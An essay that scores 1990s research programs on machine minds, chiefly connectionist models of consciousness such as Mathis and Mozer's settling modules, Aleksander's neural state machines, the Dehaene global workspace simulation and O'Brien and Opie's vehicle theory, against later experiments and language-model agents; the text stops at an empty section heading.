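# How 1990s research programs on machine minds fared against later developments

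## The three research programs and how to score them

From the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s, three groups of researchers tried to explain minds, or living things, by building them in computers. Connectionists trained networks of simple units, and some hoped these networks would account for consciousness. Designers of cognitive architectures wrote systems that were each meant to support all of an agent's thinking. Artificial life researchers let programs copy themselves and mutate, and watched what evolved. Each group formed a research program, in that its members pursued one line of work for years with shared assumptions, methods and goals. The groups also predicted what machines would come to do, and enough time has passed to check many of those predictions.

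People who choose projects in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend, are now in roughly the same position as those researchers in 1990. They commit money and careers to a line of work before anyone knows its value. The results of the older programs can help in judging the newer ones, though less directly than it first seems.

### Rules, networks and evolving programs

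From the late 1950s through the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists pictured the mind as a device that manipulates symbols by rules, like a computer running a program. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give an example from English grammar. If the goal is to form the past tense of a verb, the system fetches the verb's sounds, attaches "-d", and adjusts the ending to suit the last sound. This is a production rule, an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the small store of what the system is currently dealing with. The rule works for "walk" and for newly invented verbs, but it fails on "go". Verbs like "keep" are more awkward, because the rule gets the ending of "kept" right but the vowel wrong, and English has many such words.

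A neural network contains no such rule. It consists of units that add up the signals they receive from other units and send out their own signals over connections of varying strength. To train the network, a researcher feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer, and has an algorithm adjust every connection strength slightly to reduce the error. After this has been repeated with thousands or billions of examples, the output is usually accurate. What the network has learned about past tenses is spread across its connections, so "keep" can partly follow the regular pattern. The usual algorithm for networks with several layers is backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularized it in a 1986 paper, though they were not the first to find it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

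To evolve a program, a researcher supplies a simple ancestor or a mixture of instructions, lets the computer copy it with occasional random errors, and makes the copies compete for something scarce, such as memory or processor time. Variants that copy well become common. Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990) describes an early attempt by Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Rasmussen used the instruction set of the programming game Core Wars, limited the energy available for running instructions, and let mutation and selection act. The raw mixture never produced a self-sustaining organism, but when he set the starting conditions by hand, different instructions dominated the population in waves.

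### What the three programs wanted

Connectionists hold that networks of simple units with learned connection strengths are the best models of minds. The idea lost favor around 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, an analysis of what the networks of the day could not compute. It was decades old when it returned in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), two volumes from a group led by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Hinton. *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) quotes one observer who thought the cognitive science meetings of about 1988 had begun to look like "connectionist pep rallies". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionists wanted to replace formal rules of inference and sentence-like representations with diffuse patterns of activity.

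Work on consciousness joined this revival from outside and had no single leader. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars published his theory of a global workspace, a limited store that makes its contents available to many specialized processes at once. In 1990 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch declared consciousness ready for empirical study. Horgan (2016), in *Flashback*, attributes much of the surge of interest that followed to Koch. The modelers wanted to know what has to happen in a network for one piece of information to become conscious while the rest does not. This is mostly a question about access consciousness, which means that information is available for report, reasoning and action. Phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to have the information, is a separate and harder matter.

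Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the founders of AI, was the clear leader in cognitive architectures. He complained that psychology had accumulated regularities and small theories without ever putting them together, and he argued this in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, asked for theories that cover perception, thought and action. He applied one system, Soar, to tasks as different as transcription typing, syllogisms and children's reasoning about a balance beam. He built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. The other leading candidate was ACT-R, from John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon. Both systems run on production rules. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, define an architecture as the fixed structure within which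 thinking takes place, which stays the same while knowledge changes. Newell offered Soar as an exemplar and did not claim it was the only candidate. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, report his comparison with the high jump, where each newcomer has to clear a higher bar just to qualify as the record rises.

Artificial life began as a field in September 1987, when the computer scientist Christopher Langton organized a workshop at Los Alamos that drew about 160 scientists. The second conference, in February 1990, drew about 340 and, by Yaeger's account, quite a number of journalists. Dorin and Stepney (2024) recall in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* that Langton wanted to study "life as it could be" and to derive from it a biology general enough to cover life anywhere, in any material. Researchers worked from the bottom up. They wrote simple rules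 for many small parts, gave no part control of the whole, and looked for lifelike behavior in the result. A long-standing goal was open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things. The field overlapped with research on machine minds. *The past, present, and future of artificial life*, a 2014 review, cites the view that flourishing in a changing and uncertain environment takes at least rudimentary intelligence, and some researchers saw artificial life as a route to AI.

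All three programs had very little computing power. In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Moravec estimated that individual AI programs had about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because funding shrank and more people shared it, and that power then doubled yearly. An earlier draft, Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies questions whether power was flat before 1990, since some AI researchers apparently had access to Connection Machines, large parallel computers. Even so, the general picture of scarce computing power holds. At the 1990 conference, Tommaso Toffoli of MIT presented special hardware for artificial life simulations that he rated at a thirtieth of a Cray supercomputer and called a "scientific toy". He said that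 going from molecules to cells would multiply the size of a simulation by a billion or more.

### Language models and agents

Comparing this old work with current AI mostly means comparing it with language models. A language model is a very large neural network that takes in text and produces text. It learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time.

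To make a language-model agent, a developer runs the model in a loop with memory, tools and control software. The software gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, and the model writes the next step, such as a search or a command to run code. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. Many agents also store notes separately so that they outlast the context window. This design resembles Soar, though the resemblance may be somewhat misleading.

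### Scoring parts instead of wholes

A research program such as connectionism is too large and flexible to be usefully judged as simply right or wrong. Critics said as much at the time. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that Newell had not dealt with the problem of irrelevant specification. To run, a computer program must specify many details unrelated to the theory, so a good or bad match with human behavior may come from those details. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, considers the related charge that no experiment can directly falsify an architecture. Newell had replied by appealing to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programs by how they develop over time. Cooper thinks this reply can work, though he finds that Soar's development followed Lakatos only loosely.

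Each program is easier to score when divided into its predictions, methods, and concepts. Newell predicted that one architecture could cover the whole range of human cognition. His method was to write a running system and compare it with human data, and his concepts included the production rule. Any of these can fail without the others failing, so each gets its own verdict, one of five.

| Verdict | Meaning |
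|---|---|
| Held up | Tests confirmed it, or people still use it |
| Reinvented | It came back without traceable descent from the original |
| Abandoned | Researchers dropped it untested |
| Refuted | Researchers tested it and it failed |
| Undecided | Nobody has tested it, or it is not yet due |

The idea of training layered networks on examples has lasted. Rogers and McClelland say the deep networks of the 2010s build on key PDP ideas, and language models are also deep networks.

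Memory in agents is an example of reinvention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that language-model agents are "rediscovering empirically" distinctions between kinds of memory that architecture researchers spent decades formalizing. But each case needs checking, because the same survey describes CoALA, a 2024 framework that deliberately adapted the older scheme for language agents, and a designer who worked from CoALA inherited the idea.

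HPSA77 is an example of an abandoned design, although it dates from before the 1990s. Newell designed it to treat human speech perception as a production system, but according to Laird and Rosenbloom he never implemented it. They add that it influenced Rosenbloom's later system XAPS, so some of its ideas survived.

The most clearly refuted claim came from the critics of neural networks. Minsky and Papert had conjectured, based on what they called intuitive judgment, that adding layers would not overcome the limits they had proved for simpler networks. By the early 1980s researchers had learning rules for networks with more layers, and Berkeley writes that the results showed the conjecture was too hasty. Forty years of further results have confirmed that it was wrong.

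The question of phenomenal consciousness in machines remains undecided, and there is still no test that would settle it. At a 1994 conference in Tucson, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that even a thermostat might have some simple experience. According to Horgan, Koch retorted, "How do I even know you're conscious?"

### Hindsight, survivorship and loose resemblance

To score the programs fairly, we have to ask what the evidence of the day supported, which is hard now that we know large networks on fast computers won. In 1974 Moravec wrote up a rough estimate that matching the brain would take a trillion operations per second, about a million times what AI researchers had. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his colleagues thought this horribly pessimistic. His advisor John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing computers were good enough and that the field lacked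 only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy was wrong, but not because he was ignorant.

Hindsight also distorts the histories. Berkeley points out that Minsky built a learning machine on network principles in 1951 and put "neural nets" in the title of his 1954 dissertation, yet in the standard history two camps fought from the start and Minsky killed off networks. Work on networks did decline after *Perceptrons*, but rule-based programs were also producing more impressive demonstrations at the time, including one that solved algebra word problems in restricted English. Berkeley partly blames the PDP volumes, written by the winning side, for the partisan version. The best protection is to prefer documents from the period. In 1992, for example, Laird and Rosenbloom had good reason to promote Soar, but they wrote that after ten years it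 still felt "too early to predict" what would become of it.

Survivorship bias is the bigger problem for cognitive architectures. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that there are around three hundred architectures, at least one-third of them still active. No exhaustive list exists, but they found 195 in 17 surveys, catalogs and other sources. A small group (ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, ICARUS, EPIC, LIDA and a few others) appeared in most of those sources, while the rest got brief mentions in online catalogs. Studying Soar alone can't show why it lasted, because the abandoned architectures may have had the same features.

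Even careful selection overstates the share of architectures that are still active. Kotseruba and Tsotsos limited their review to 84 implemented architectures with at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 (58 percent) were active, compared with roughly one-third of the whole field. Their bar for "active" was also low, since one publication in 2016, or a website update or code change within the past year, was enough.

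A program can also keep its name while its ideas change. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) describes Soar 9 as the result of over 30 years of continuing development. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that Soar 9 added non-symbolic elements, so the name's survival does not mean that every idea in the Soar of 1990 survived. Artificial life has the opposite problem. According to the 2014 review, biologists now commonly use computer models that would have counted as artificial life twenty years earlier, but they call the work biology, so a search for the old label alone would undercount the program's success.

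People who want the past to matter can read too much into loose resemblances, because old terms fit new parts very easily. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, treats working memory as the analogue of a model's context window, and episodic memory (memory for particular events) as the analogue of its long-term storage. This comparison is a fine way to explain agents to a newcomer, but it is very weak evidence that 1990s theory anticipated them, because any system that does a long task must keep some things at hand and other things in storage.

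*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It treats architecture names as too coarse, since ACT-R and Soar both use production rules but work quite differently. Instead, it breaks each mechanism into a chain: the state it reads, the trigger that sets it off, the action it takes, the change that follows, and what the system learns. In Soar, the trigger might be a choice between actions that the system cannot resolve. The system then opens a smaller problem about that choice and returns the answer to the original one. A modern agent that merely "breaks tasks into subtasks" matches the middle of this chain and perhaps nothing else. The more links match, the less likely it is that the two mechanisms share only vocabulary. Even a full match would not show whether the later designers took the idea from the earlier ones (lineage) or arrived at it themselves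 (convergence), which would take citations, code or testimony to establish.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Running a theoretical model can show that a mechanism is sufficient for some effect, but not that brains use it. Experiments on people show more when rival theories predict different results. In experiments on language models, researchers can read and alter every connection, which no brain scanner allows. Both kinds of experiment mainly provide evidence about access consciousness.

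Fit to human behavior is good evidence when one fixed model matches people on many tasks. A close match on one task proves little if the modeler could adjust the model's parameters freely. Laird and Rosenbloom mention a tool that Newell and Thad Polk developed for fitting models of this sort, which handled models with well over ten billion possible parameter settings.

A great advantage of digital evolution experiments is that anyone can rerun them. If something complex evolves in even one run, that proves it can happen under the experiment's rules. Failures are harder to interpret, because a larger memory or a longer run might have changed the outcome.

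Systems in practical use show that somebody found a method worth using, a test that many theories never face. Kotseruba and Tsotsos gathered information on over 900 practical projects. But a useful training simulator can rest on a false theory of mind. Forecasts are the clearest evidence when the forecaster named a year and a checkable outcome, but most did neither. Comparisons with current AI systems are the most common evidence and the easiest to get wrong, so they should count for little until someone has checked the mechanism and traced where it came from.

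## Theory: how connectionist models explained consciousness

Most connectionists who modeled consciousness in the 1990s started from the way networks settle into stable patterns. If a network's connections run in loops, activity keeps circulating after an input arrives, often until the pattern of activity stops changing. This final pattern is called an attractor because the network reaches it from many nearby starting points. For example, a smudged word and a clean one can lead to the same attractor. In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) trace the link with consciousness to the PDP volumes of 1986, where Rumelhart and his colleagues suggested that consciousness consists of a sequence of interpretations, each a relatively stable state of the network.

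To turn that suggestion into a theory, someone had to decide which units count, how long a state must last, and whether the state must also have some effect.

### States that last

Donald Mathis and Michael Mozer, computer scientists at the University of Colorado, asked how a person's information processing differs when the person is conscious of something and when they are not. They left aside the felt quality of experience. *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness* (1995) divides the mind into specialized modules for jobs such as recognizing words or planning movements. Each module works in two stages. A network without loops first produces a fast, rough answer. A second network, with loops, then moves that answer to the nearest pattern that other modules can use. This cleanup stage has information about which answers are well formed, but not about which answer is correct.

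In this theory, the output of any module becomes conscious if it persists long enough. The theory has no special module for consciousness and no central store, which sets it apart from Baars's global workspace.

To find out what settling is good for, Mathis and Mozer trained one module to add two-digit numbers in three steps. Given 48 + 62, it first had to produce the final 0 and a carried 1, then the middle digit and the next carry, and then the leading 1. The module took each partial result as input for the next step. With cleanup, it did better on new problems at every training-set size, because cleanup removed small errors before they could build up. It also paused at each partial result, much as a person doing the sum is aware of each result but not of how it came to mind. But Mathis and Mozer had wired the cleanup connections by hand, so the module did not have to learn which patterns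 represented digits.

In another simulation, they trained a module on the sequences ABCD and AEFG and then started it with A. With cleanup it went to B and finished ABCD, but without cleanup it blended the two sequences and broke down. They also connected two modules in series and held a pattern in the first. A well-formed pattern held for 50 time steps changed the second module's state, but one held for 30 steps did not, and neither did a mixture of two patterns. Persistent states therefore have more influence on the rest of the system, including the parts that produce speech.

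These simulations show that settling helps a network, but not that settling is consciousness. *Conscious and Unconscious Perception* (Mathis and Mozer, 1996) came closer to a test by modeling three published experiments on people. In one, Anthony Marcel (1980) showed people a context word, then an ambiguous word such as "palm", then a target, and asked whether the target was a real word. When people saw the ambiguous word clearly, they responded faster only if the target matched the meaning the context suggested (499 milliseconds, against 541 for unrelated words). When Marcel hid the ambiguous word after about 10 milliseconds, so that people did not notice it, both meanings helped (511 and 520 milliseconds, against 548).

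The simulated module produced the same pattern. With a long exposure, it settled into the attractor for one meaning, which made that attractor easier to reach the next time. With a short exposure, it drifted near the attractors for both meanings before returning to rest, and both became slightly easier to reach. So a word's meaning has to be selected before the person can be aware of it.

The second experiment, from 1962, used a flash of light that people fail to see when two flanking squares follow it about 75 milliseconds later. People still pressed a button in about 160 milliseconds, as quickly as when they saw the flash. In the model, the button press depends on the first burst of activity, while awareness depends on activity becoming stable, so the press can occur without awareness. The model matches the data, but Mathis and Mozer built the masking effect into the first stage instead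 of deriving it. In the third experiment, people's unhurried answers about a blurred word were right 93 percent of the time after a wrong hurried guess and 99 percent of the time after a correct one. The model reproduced this difference too, although Mathis and Mozer noted that some third factor could explain both answers.

Mathis and Mozer also predicted that a stronger context should reduce the unconscious help that the other meaning gives, and that the gap between responding and seeing should shrink when people have to make a finer judgment, such as telling a square from a circle. Finding a stable, well-formed state that people are never aware of would damage the theory most. But to recognize one, an experimenter would need to know what the modules are and how long a state must last, and Mathis and Mozer had settled neither. They conceded in 1995 that without an exact list of modules the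 framework was "lacking as a rigorous, testable theory".

### Aleksander's neural state machines

Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, came to the subject wanting to build a conscious machine. In *Impossible Minds* (1996) he described the brain as a neural state machine. In engineering, a state machine is a device whose next state depends on both its present input and its present state. A three-digit combination lock is an example, because its response to the last digit depends on the two already entered. In Aleksander's model, the states were the firing patterns of a network with loops.

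During training, the network copies the pattern on its sensory neurons onto the inner neurons that hold its state, so the inner pattern resembles what the machine is sensing. Later the network can return to that pattern with no input, or run through a series of patterns in the order they occurred. Aleksander regarded this as a simple form of imagination. His central postulate was that an organism's sensations are due to the firing of some of its state neurons, which acquired their patterns by this copying. He and his colleagues wrote software called MAGNUS to run such networks.

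It is hard to say what evidence would count against the postulate, because it refers only to "some" neurons. If researchers find a pattern without sensation in one group of neurons, they can always conclude that they looked at the wrong group. A running system can show that a network re-creates a scene it no longer receives, which is a real result about memory, but it can't show that the network has a sensation of the scene.

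### The workspace and the Stroop task

Baars had described his global workspace in psychological terms, without saying which neurons might form it. Ten years later, three neuroscientists in Paris, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, proposed an answer in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998). They began with the puzzle that seeing feels easy although it takes an enormous amount of computation, while subtracting 9 from 37 needs concentration although it takes very little.

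The global workspace model divides the cortex into two overlapping systems. One consists of many specialized processors with mostly short connections. The other is the workspace, a population of neurons with long-range connections, spread over many areas but most common in the prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex. The workspace connects to five kinds of processors: perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Because some of these processors control speech and gesture, a person can report whatever is in the workspace.

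Several processors can work on different things at once, but the workspace holds only one pattern at a time. A pattern suddenly takes over the workspace, excluding all others, and can then sustain itself after the stimulus has gone. Dehaene's group later called this sudden takeover ignition.

To show that the idea could work, they simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees, for example, the word "green" printed in red ink and has to say "red". This is hard because reading is a stronger habit than naming colors. The simulated network had four units each for color words, ink colors and spoken names. Words and inks both had direct connections to names, but the connections from words were stronger.

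The workspace acts on these units by adjusting how strongly they respond. The activity of each excitatory unit is

activity = sigmoid(A × F(D)),

where A is the sum of its ordinary inputs, D is the sum of the signals coming down from the workspace, and the sigmoid squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. F(D) equals 1 when the workspace sends nothing, rises toward 2 when it sends encouragement, and falls toward 0 when it sends suppression. In other words, the workspace can nearly double a unit's ordinary input or nearly cancel it.

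The simulation ran for 200 trials, starting with only easy tasks. When the network named a color with no word present, the direct connections were enough, and any workspace activity soon faded. Reading a word printed in conflicting ink was just as easy, because the word's stronger connections inhibited the other answer.

After trial 20, without warning, only naming the ink color earned a reward. The network kept reading the word and received repeated error signals. Each error raised vigilance, a signal that makes the workspace more active, by half the remaining distance to its maximum, while each correct answer lowered it by only a tenth. Each error also halved the short-term strength of the connections between workspace units that were active at the time, so the current pattern of activity collapsed and another, partly random, replaced it.

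The network tried patterns like this for about 30 trials until it reached one that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units, so the habitual answer no longer dominated. Reward strengthened this pattern, which then persisted. The network performed the task well as long as the workspace remained active. Any lapse caused an error, which immediately restored the activity.

With practice, the processors gradually learned to do the task without the workspace. After each trial, every direct connection changed by an amount proportional to R × S<sub>pre</sub> × (2S<sub>post</sub> − 1), where R is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and the two S terms are the activities of the sending and receiving units. A correct answer strengthened connections between units that were active together and weakened those from an active unit to an inactive one. Over many trials, the connections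 from inks to names grew stronger and those from words to names grew weaker.

Earlier Stroop models had a built-in unit for the rule "name the ink". This network had none, but in repeated runs from different random connections, it always found a suitable pattern within about 5 to 50 trials. The connections to and from the workspace were patchy, which made it very likely that some group of workspace units already had roughly the right connections. Reward only had to select that group. This works well when the choice is between two inputs, but Dehaene and colleagues left open how much ready-made variety a brain would need to learn thousands of tasks.

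The simulation committed them to a list of claims about when brain areas rich in workspace neurons should be active:

- They are inactive during routine tasks.
- They become active suddenly when a new, non-routine task begins.
- Their activity varies partly at random while the person is learning the task.
- It is high and stable while the person does a known task that still takes effort.
- It declines as the task becomes routine.
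- It returns sharply after an error.
- It continues through a delay between stimulus and response, even in a task as easy as color naming.
- It temporarily recruits, from above, the processors that the task needs.

They also expected the areas active in effortful tasks to be the ones with the most long-distance connections, and activity in distant areas to become more coordinated during these tasks. They predicted a separate class of inhibitory neurons that are active only when a person is deliberately ignoring something. An effortful, conscious task that did not activate the areas with long-distance connections would count heavily against the model, and so would two unrelated patterns occupying the workspace at once.

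Some of these were not strictly predictions, because Dehaene and colleagues cited brain scans published before 1998 in which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate behaved much as the list describes. Agreement with those scans shows that the model fits what people knew when it was built. The claims about inhibitory neurons and the layers of the cortex were riskier.

The 1998 simulation also leaves a gap between effort and consciousness. Its workspace is quiet when the network names a plain patch of color, yet a person doing this surely sees the color, so workspace activity can't simply be the same thing as consciousness. During the Stroop task, the workspace holds something closer to an instruction about what to attend to than to something seen. Dehaene and colleagues were careful to say that they were not offering a full description of a conscious workspace. In *Towards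 a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) argued more broadly that much processing happens without consciousness, that attention is a precondition for consciousness, and that some tasks require consciousness, including keeping information in mind and combining operations in new ways. Later experiments mostly tested this wider theory.

### Experience as the pattern itself

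Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie, philosophers at the University of Adelaide, proposed that a phenomenal experience is a stable pattern of activation in a network of real neurons. A pattern is stable, in their sense, when the neurons are firing simultaneously at a constant rate. On their account, it doesn't matter whether the pattern goes on to affect speech, memory or anything else. They thought the workspace theory was wrong to explain consciousness by what happens to a representation.

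The connectionist vehicle theory explained consciousness by a representation's vehicle, the physical thing that carries its content, as ink carries the content of a sentence. In process theories such as Baars's, a representation becomes conscious through what the system does with it.

The argument depends on a difference between networks and rule-following programs. A conventional program has to write out its data as symbols before it can use them. If the mind works this way, most of its symbols must be unconscious, because people are aware of very little of their own processing. Being written out as a symbol therefore can't be what makes something conscious. A network uses everything stored in its connections whenever it responds, without first turning it into a pattern of activity. Unconscious thinking can then happen in the connections, and stable patterns of activity can be the conscious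 part.

O'Brien and Opie accepted that, on their theory, a person has many separate experiences at any moment, because the brain contains hundreds or thousands of networks. They thought cases of brain damage supported this. One patient could no longer see motion, so tea looked frozen as she poured it, but her perception of other visual features seemed normal. If each network produces its own part of experience, losing one network should remove only that part.

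The theory also implies that a digital simulation of a network has no experiences. The computer stores numbers that describe a pattern of activation, and O'Brien and Opie compared this to a simulated hurricane, which is not a hurricane. If they are right, a language model running on ordinary digital chips has no experiences, whatever it writes about itself.

O'Brien and Opie's theory claims that whenever the brain represents something in a stable pattern, the person experiences it. Much of psychology appeared to show otherwise. In some experiments, people listened to an ambiguous sentence in one ear while a clue to its meaning played in the other. The clue influenced how they understood the sentence, although afterwards they could report nothing systematic about it. O'Brien and Opie answered that the listeners may have heard the clue briefly and forgotten it, and that the effect vanished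 in experiments with better control over attention. By 1986 Richard Corteen, who had helped develop this method, had come to think it "ill-suited to the study of unconscious processing".

### Representations or processes

In *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, O'Brien and Opie (1997) also argue against process theories in general, taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett as the most consistent process theorist. Dennett compared consciousness to fame, calling it "cerebral celebrity". On his view, a content is conscious if it wins out over others and has lasting effects on memory and behavior. But then a pain consists of reactions, and it is hard to see how it could also cause them, whereas most people think they pull a hand away because it hurts.

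A process theorist could say that a conscious content only has to be available to have such effects. O'Brien and Opie replied that almost any representation in the brain might become influential in the next moment, depending on what happens, so availability does not separate conscious contents from the rest. This is a fair criticism of some theories, but it does not apply to the workspace model of the following year. In that model, a pattern either occupies the workspace or does not, so occupying it is a definite present state, and that state also causes the amplification and suppression that follow.

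*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 1999 article with more than twenty commentaries, most of them critical. The evidence hardest to explain came from Marco Zorzi and Carlo Umiltà, who cited patients with neglect. After damage to the right parietal lobe, these patients ignore everything on their left. When experimenters showed such patients a picture on the neglected side, the patients were completely unaware of it, but they responded faster to a related picture on the other side. In most network models, one item speeds up the response to the next because its pattern of activity partly persists when the next arrives. Stored connection strengths explain this speedup poorly, so the patients seem to have an active representation of the first picture's meaning without any experience of it.

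Robert Kentridge added newer findings on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see. O'Brien and Opie had suggested that such patients might have some faint experience. In the newer studies, experimenters asked patients after each trial whether they had experienced anything at all. On some trials, patients said no but still judged the stimulus correctly.

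Other critics argued that the theory was really about processes rather than vehicles. Hugh Clapin pointed out that whether information counts as explicit depends on how easily the rest of the system can use it. Dennett and Chris Westbury argued that stability also depends on the rest of the system, since a pattern that cycles in time can count as stable for a network that samples it at the right moments but not for others. They also asked why a stable pattern that never affected anything should count as part of someone's experience.

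The computer scientist Drew McDermott made what is probably the deepest objection. If experience is a stable pattern, a person's report of it is a separate, later event, and the experience would exist without the report. The theory doesn't explain why people can describe their experiences, and it allows most of a person's experiences to be permanently hidden from them. A process theory could predict everything a doctor or experimenter can measure, including when people will say that they are conscious, so the two kinds of theory would never compete over the same facts.

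There was also the question of where to stop. Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes imagined a real network built from electronic chips and holding a stable pattern, and thought everyone would agree it was no more conscious than a thermostat. (Chalmers, given his remark about thermostats in Tucson, presumably would not have.)

In their reply, O'Brien and Opie kept to the central claim that experience depends on what the brain's representations are, not on what they do. They addressed objections about whether the proposal made sense and whether it fitted the evidence, then discussed how so many separate experiences could belong to one active subject. They had already partly answered McDermott in the article itself, where they argued that process theorists confuse cause and effect, because experiences usually have widespread effects that are easy to mistake for the experiences themselves. They also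 allowed that a damaged brain might have experiences it can't pass on to the systems that would report them.

This could also explain neglect, if the patient does experience the picture on the left but the experience never reaches speech. But if an experience can exist without the person being able to report it in any way, a sincere denial no longer counts against the theory, and it is hard to think what would. O'Brien and Opie had called their theory a simple empirical hypothesis with testable consequences, and this defense removes most of those consequences.

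Process theorists also have a weakness. They can explain access consciousness, but they assume the further step to phenomenal consciousness, and the Stroop simulation does not support that assumption. McDermott himself found their explanation of experience unsatisfying, though he thought it might be correct.

### What became of the models

Later researchers mostly stopped treating stability and the workspace as rival explanations. Maia and Cleeremans's *Consciousness* (2005) reviewed a decade of connectionist models and found the same mechanism in models of attention, working memory, self-control and the global workspace. Patterns of activity compete by inhibiting each other, and signals from the prefrontal cortex influence which pattern wins. One of these models, from Dehaene's group, covers the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two items shown in quick succession.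 Activity from the first item sustains itself through loops in the network and inhibits the second item at the higher stages, where the two compete.

Maia and Cleeremans took as their working hypothesis that the winning coalition of neurons determines both what a person experiences and what information the person can use. Stability would then have a different role, as partly a cause of consciousness and partly a result of it. A strong, lasting pattern is more likely to join the winning coalition, and the other members then help to keep it active. They thought that strong, sustained firing might be necessary for consciousness, but that few people would call it sufficient. They also doubted that the brain has the sealed-off modules in Dehaene's models, since the cortex has return connections at every level, though they allowed that this might be only a difference of emphasis.

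Researchers still use the concept of a neural workspace. Changeux and Dehaene (2008) reviewed a family of simulations, some with detailed neurons and spontaneous activity and others with minimal networks for effortful tasks. Dehaene (2026) still presented the theory in a February lecture at the Collège de France, with the 1998 paper as one of its founding statements. Continued use by its own author is weak evidence that the theory is true, and the experiments on people are a much better guide.

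Mathis and Mozer's idea that stability matters has also held up, as one condition among others. Their stronger claim, that a persistent, well-formed state in any module is enough for awareness, is undecided. The neglect findings count against it somewhat, but a defender could say that the neglected picture never produced a stable state, and the theory gives no independent way to check. Some later work built directly on the model. St. Clair and Noelle (2010), in *A Biologically Plausible Account of the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, took up the same claim about stable representations and tried to replace the hand-wired network with one closer to real brains.

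Aleksander's postulate is undecided too. He later divided consciousness into abilities, such as depicting the world, imagining, attending and planning, that engineers can look for one by one in a machine. That made his program easier to check as engineering, but finding all these abilities in a machine would still not show that it has sensations.

O'Brien and Opie's theory is the hardest to judge. The neglect and blindsight results come close to refuting it if people's reports are reliable evidence of what they experience. If reports can miss some experiences, no experiment so far has tested it. It is fairest to call the theory undecided, and it may stay that way because every known method of detecting experience relies at some point on a person's ability to report it or act on it.

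## Experiments: testing the global workspace in brains and language models

Researchers have tested the global workspace harder than any other 1990s model of consciousness. For a long time they could test it only on people and animals. Since July 2026 they have also had evidence from language models, where an experimenter can replace the pattern for one concept with the pattern for another and observe what changes. Although the theory is about brains, the evidence from language models has so far supported it more than the evidence from people has.

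### Rival theories tested on people

In March 2018 a small group of researchers met in Seattle to plan an experiment that could count against both of two leading theories of consciousness, the workspace theory and its rival, integrated information theory. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system act on one another as a single whole, and it arises mainly in the back of the cortex. Dehaene represented the workspace theory. Giulio Tononi, who had devised integrated information theory, represented it with Melanie Boly and Koch. Both camps helped to write the predictions. Researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiment, and they registered the predictions in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the data. *Nature* published the result in 2025 as ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and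 integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for between half a second and a second and a half. Two laboratories measured blood flow with fMRI, which shows fairly precisely where the brain is active. Two more used magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is better at showing when the brain is active. Three sites recorded from electrodes inside patients' skulls, which show both where and when, but only in the places where surgeons have put an electrode.

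The workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex carries the content of what a person sees. It also predicts that this area ignites twice, once when a picture appears and again when it disappears, because both events change what the person is conscious of. The rival theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture does, with areas there synchronized throughout.

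The results supported some predictions of each theory and contradicted others. Prefrontal activity revealed the category of object people were viewing but not its orientation, although they could plainly see that too. The ignition that the workspace theory predicted when the picture disappeared was also generally absent. The theory did better on communication between regions, since frontal and early visual areas briefly synchronized in a way that depended on the picture. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that responses at the back of the brain would track the picture's duration, but the lasting synchronization it required there did not appear.

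Defenders of the workspace theory replied that participants may not have consciously registered the moment the picture vanished, since nobody had asked them about it. They also argued that prefrontal neurons with different functions are so intermixed that these recording methods can miss what the neurons represent. Both replies may be right, but Dehaene had helped choose the predictions before anyone saw the data, so it is fair to call the two failed predictions refuted as registered. The theory itself is harder to refute, because its defenders can give up the second ignition and keep the idea of broadcasting. The study also did not test most of the claims from the 1998 simulation, because those concerned effortful tasks and looking at a clear picture takes no effort.

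### How the Jacobian lens works

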